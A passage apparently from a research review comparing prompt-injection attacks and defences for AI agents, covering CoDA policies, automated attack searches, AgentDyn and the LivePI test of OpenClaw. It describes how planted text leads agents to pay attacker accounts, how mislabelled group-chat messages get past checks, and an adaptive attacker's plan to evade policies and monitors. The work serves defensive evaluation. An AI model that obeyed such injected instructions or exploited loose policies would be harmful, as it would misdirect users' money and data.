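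Cardei and colleagues then ran the search against the agent with CoDA in place. For one set of policies, they revised a model's drafts over several rounds with human checks. Against these policies, the search succeeded in no cases in any environment. They also tested policies that a commercial model wrote in one attempt from the user's request and the list of tools. The search again succeeded in no Slack, workspace or travel cases, but it succeeded in roughly a tenth of the banking cases.

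| Banking policy | Cases broken by the search | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| Written by Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.0% | 50.7% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.8% | 54.9% |
| Written by Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 52.1% |
| Refined with human checks | 0% | 44.4% |

Between 1.3% and 1.5% of the fixed banking attacks had succeeded against the policies written by models. A developer relying on that figure would have estimated a breach rate several times too low.

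If CoDA enforced its rules correctly, every successful attack used only calls that the policy allowed, which means the policies were too loose. Narisetty and colleagues left open whether an adaptive attack can succeed using only authorised actions. In these banking tests, it apparently could.

The running example suggests a reason. CoDA's rule for banking arguments accepts values from the user's request and can check named recipients against existing account records, but it cannot use a number found in a file, such as the account number on the bill. With no authorised value to compare against, the rule does nothing, so the agent can pay any account. This explanation is an inference, because Cardei and colleagues do not break down the successful attacks this way. It fits Yu and colleagues' test, in which most successful attacks on Progent involved paying a bill.

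The human-checked policies closed the gap, but they lowered the agent's completion rate on banking tasks to about 10 percentage points below its rate without a defence. Cardei and colleagues call these policies an upper bound because they refined some of them after seeing how the agent performed. Few users would put that much work into the policy for a single payment.

A simple guardrail that relied on a model to recognise injections broke fewer cases than the automatically written policies in banking, but more in Slack. The policies broke 6.3% of cases in banking and none in Slack, where the guardrail broke 4.8%.

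The attacker in this experiment did not know the policy. Cardei and colleagues argue that knowing it would not help an attacker break a sound policy, because CoDA would still block every forbidden call. But if the policy is loose, knowing it could help an attacker aim directly at the calls it allows.

### When the old attacks no longer work

Recent models make fixed checks harder to test, because they often resist AgentDojo's attacks even without the checks. Shavit's main results came from recorded runs of a 2024 model, so he also tried a live test with GPT-5.2. He paired each of ten user tasks with two attack goals and used the same "important message" attack.

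The agent received the planted text in all 20 runs but never obeyed it. Shavit did not run the test with his defence switched on, because there were no successful attacks for it to stop. He concluded that his results describe protection for older agents that are easier to fool.

Twenty runs without a successful attack are too few to show that GPT-5.2 is safe. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. But AgentDyn's much larger test also found low success rates for newer models. With no defence in place, the standard attack succeeded in 0.4% of cases against GPT-5 mini and 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Li, Wen and colleagues think this attack text was probably in the newer models' training data.

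A benchmark with so few successful attacks can't distinguish a good check from a mediocre one. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 0.9% of AgentDyn's 560 cases, or five cases. A check that stops 80% of those attacks differs from a perfect check by only one case.

The low attack success rates may mean that models now resist injected instructions in general, in which case strict checks add little security and keep the agent from finishing many tasks. But models may only have learned to recognise familiar attack texts, and then the checks may matter as much as before. The DiffusionGemma results show that the second explanation is possible, because a search found attacks that worked in most cases in three environments where the fixed attacks had almost always failed. However, DiffusionGemma is a different kind of model from GPT-5.2 and may be much easier to fool.

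Li, Wen and colleagues wrote new attacks by hand to suit AgentDyn's tasks, which raised attack success only modestly, from 0.9% to 3.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 5.0% to 5.6% for GPT-5.1. They did not run an automated search. Gray Swan's trained attacker, by contrast, broke nearly all of its coding scenarios against the Claude Fable 5.1 system. Current systems can therefore be vulnerable even when they do well on an old benchmark.

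### Testing a real installation

In LivePI, Zhao and colleagues' live test of the agent OpenClaw, many attacks succeeded against models from early 2026, although the researchers did not search for effective ones. The test's 169 attack cases combine seven places where an attacker can put text, twelve ways of presenting the instruction, and five harmful goals. When an attack aimed at a concrete effect, the researchers checked whether that effect had happened, for instance by looking for a sent email or a payment record.

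The results depended heavily on where the text appeared. The table shows attack success for the models with the highest and lowest overall rates.

| Where the attacker put the text | Cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Local documents | 50 | 30% | 0% |
| Emails | 50 | 12% | 2% |
| Gist, a site for sharing text and code | 50 | 20% | 0% |
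| All | 169 | 29.6% | 10.7% |

All five models failed every group-chat test, and Zhao and colleagues traced at least part of the cause to OpenClaw's code, which gave messages from other people in a group chat the same label as messages from the user. The models therefore had reason to treat someone else's message as a request from the user. For Claude Opus 4.6, 15 of the 18 successful attacks came through group chats. Without those cases, its attack success rate would have been about 2%.

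A test of the model alone would have missed this flaw, and so would a simulation that labelled every message correctly. The flaw also matters for fixed checks, because Progent, ToolFence and CaMeL all start from the user's request. In an installation with this flaw, they might write a policy that authorises a stranger's request, and every later check could then work correctly and still let the attack through.

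Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence that scanned incoming text for suspicious phrases and applied fixed rules to every tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. But they had written seven of the rules for risks in this test environment, and they say the result does not show general protection. They also counted an attack as stopped if the monitor sent it to a person for review. This assumes the person would refuse, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study did not.

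### What a better test needs

Each of these studies supplies something that the others lack:

| Study | Tasks that need replanning | Attacks on the defended agent | Real accounts and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | All | Fixed text | No |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Few | One hand-written adaptive text | No |
| Cardei and colleagues | Few | Automated search | No |
| LivePI | Some | Fixed set | Yes |

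A better test would combine demanding tasks with a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues set out a plan for such an attacker, who would know the policy and try several approaches. In the bill example, the attacker could:

- keep revising an email until the agent obeys it and the monitor allows the payment
- get a false account number into a source that the policy trusts, such as the bill file
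- persuade the user to approve the payment
- learn private information from what the agent does, even if it never sends that information directly

The test should measure how often these attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent finishes, how often it asks the user for help, and how much time the defence adds. The results would then distinguish a check that stops every attack by asking the user ten times a day from one that stops them all without asking.

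A test should also measure the check separately from the model. One way is to assume a model that always obeys the attacker, as Aljumaily and colleagues did in their simulation. This works no matter how well the newest models resist attacks. A live test is still needed to find out how often the model fails and whether the software labels its inputs correctly.

The people who write the rules should finish before the attacks begin, without knowing which attacks will be used. Trajectory Labs took a similar precaution by withholding its scenarios from Anthropic. LivePI could be used this way if a new team wrote rules for OpenClaw without seeing the 169 cases, and a separate team then had time to look for ways around those rules.
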